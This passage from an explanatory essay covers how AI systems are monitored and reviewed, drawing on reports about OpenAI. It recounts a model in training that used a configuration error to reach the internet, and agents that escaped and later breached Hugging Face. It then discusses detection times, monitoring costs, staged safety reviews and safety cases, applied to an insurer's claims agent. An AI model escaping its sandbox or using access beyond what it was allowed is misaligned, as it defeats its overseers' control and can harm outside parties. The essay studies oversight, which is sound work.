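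Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives two detection times. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also used the system to replay the recorded July incident, in which agents escaped and later breached Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that incident. Neither result measures drift, since a single escape can't show whether the model had become more likely to attempt one.

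The contrast with the police tip illustrates the difference between watching events as they happen and searching records afterwards. It isn't a fair basis for comparing the two companies, because the incidents differed and a sandbox escape is easier to recognise than an inappropriate form.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A false alarm can therefore interrupt useful work as well as take up a reviewer's time.

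Computing would be a minor expense for the insurer. If running the agent costs 50p a claim, an extra 20% comes to £100 a day, whereas having auditors read 100 files at £40 each costs £4,000. Access is a harder obstacle, because the insurer rents its model and can't run probes on the model's internal activity unless the supplier offers them. OpenAI's experience therefore weakens Srikumar and Nguyen's argument where companies build and run their own models, but much less where they rent them.

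### Reviews before a model moves to a new setting

The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model. Once staff start using it, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse.

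This is revalidation in response to a change in operating conditions. The model may be identical before and after release, but its users, tasks and tools will differ, so sandbox results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Reviewers also don't have to wait for an alarm, which matters when the first sign of trouble could be a serious incident.

Reviews held only when a system moves to a new stage can't deal with changes within a stage. A released model may be in use for a year with no such move while its users find new tasks for it. The operator therefore needs other triggers for review, such as a rise in errors, a new tool or a fixed date.

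OpenAI has proposed more frequent checks for training. Training changes a model's behaviour on purpose, so evidence from the start of a run can soon be out of date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

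The insurer could divide its claims agent's work into similar stages. At first the agent would only suggest routes to adjusters, then it would route claims below £500 by itself, and finally it would also pay them. Good results at the first stage would come while an adjuster was checking every suggestion, so the insurer would need new evidence before letting the agent act alone.
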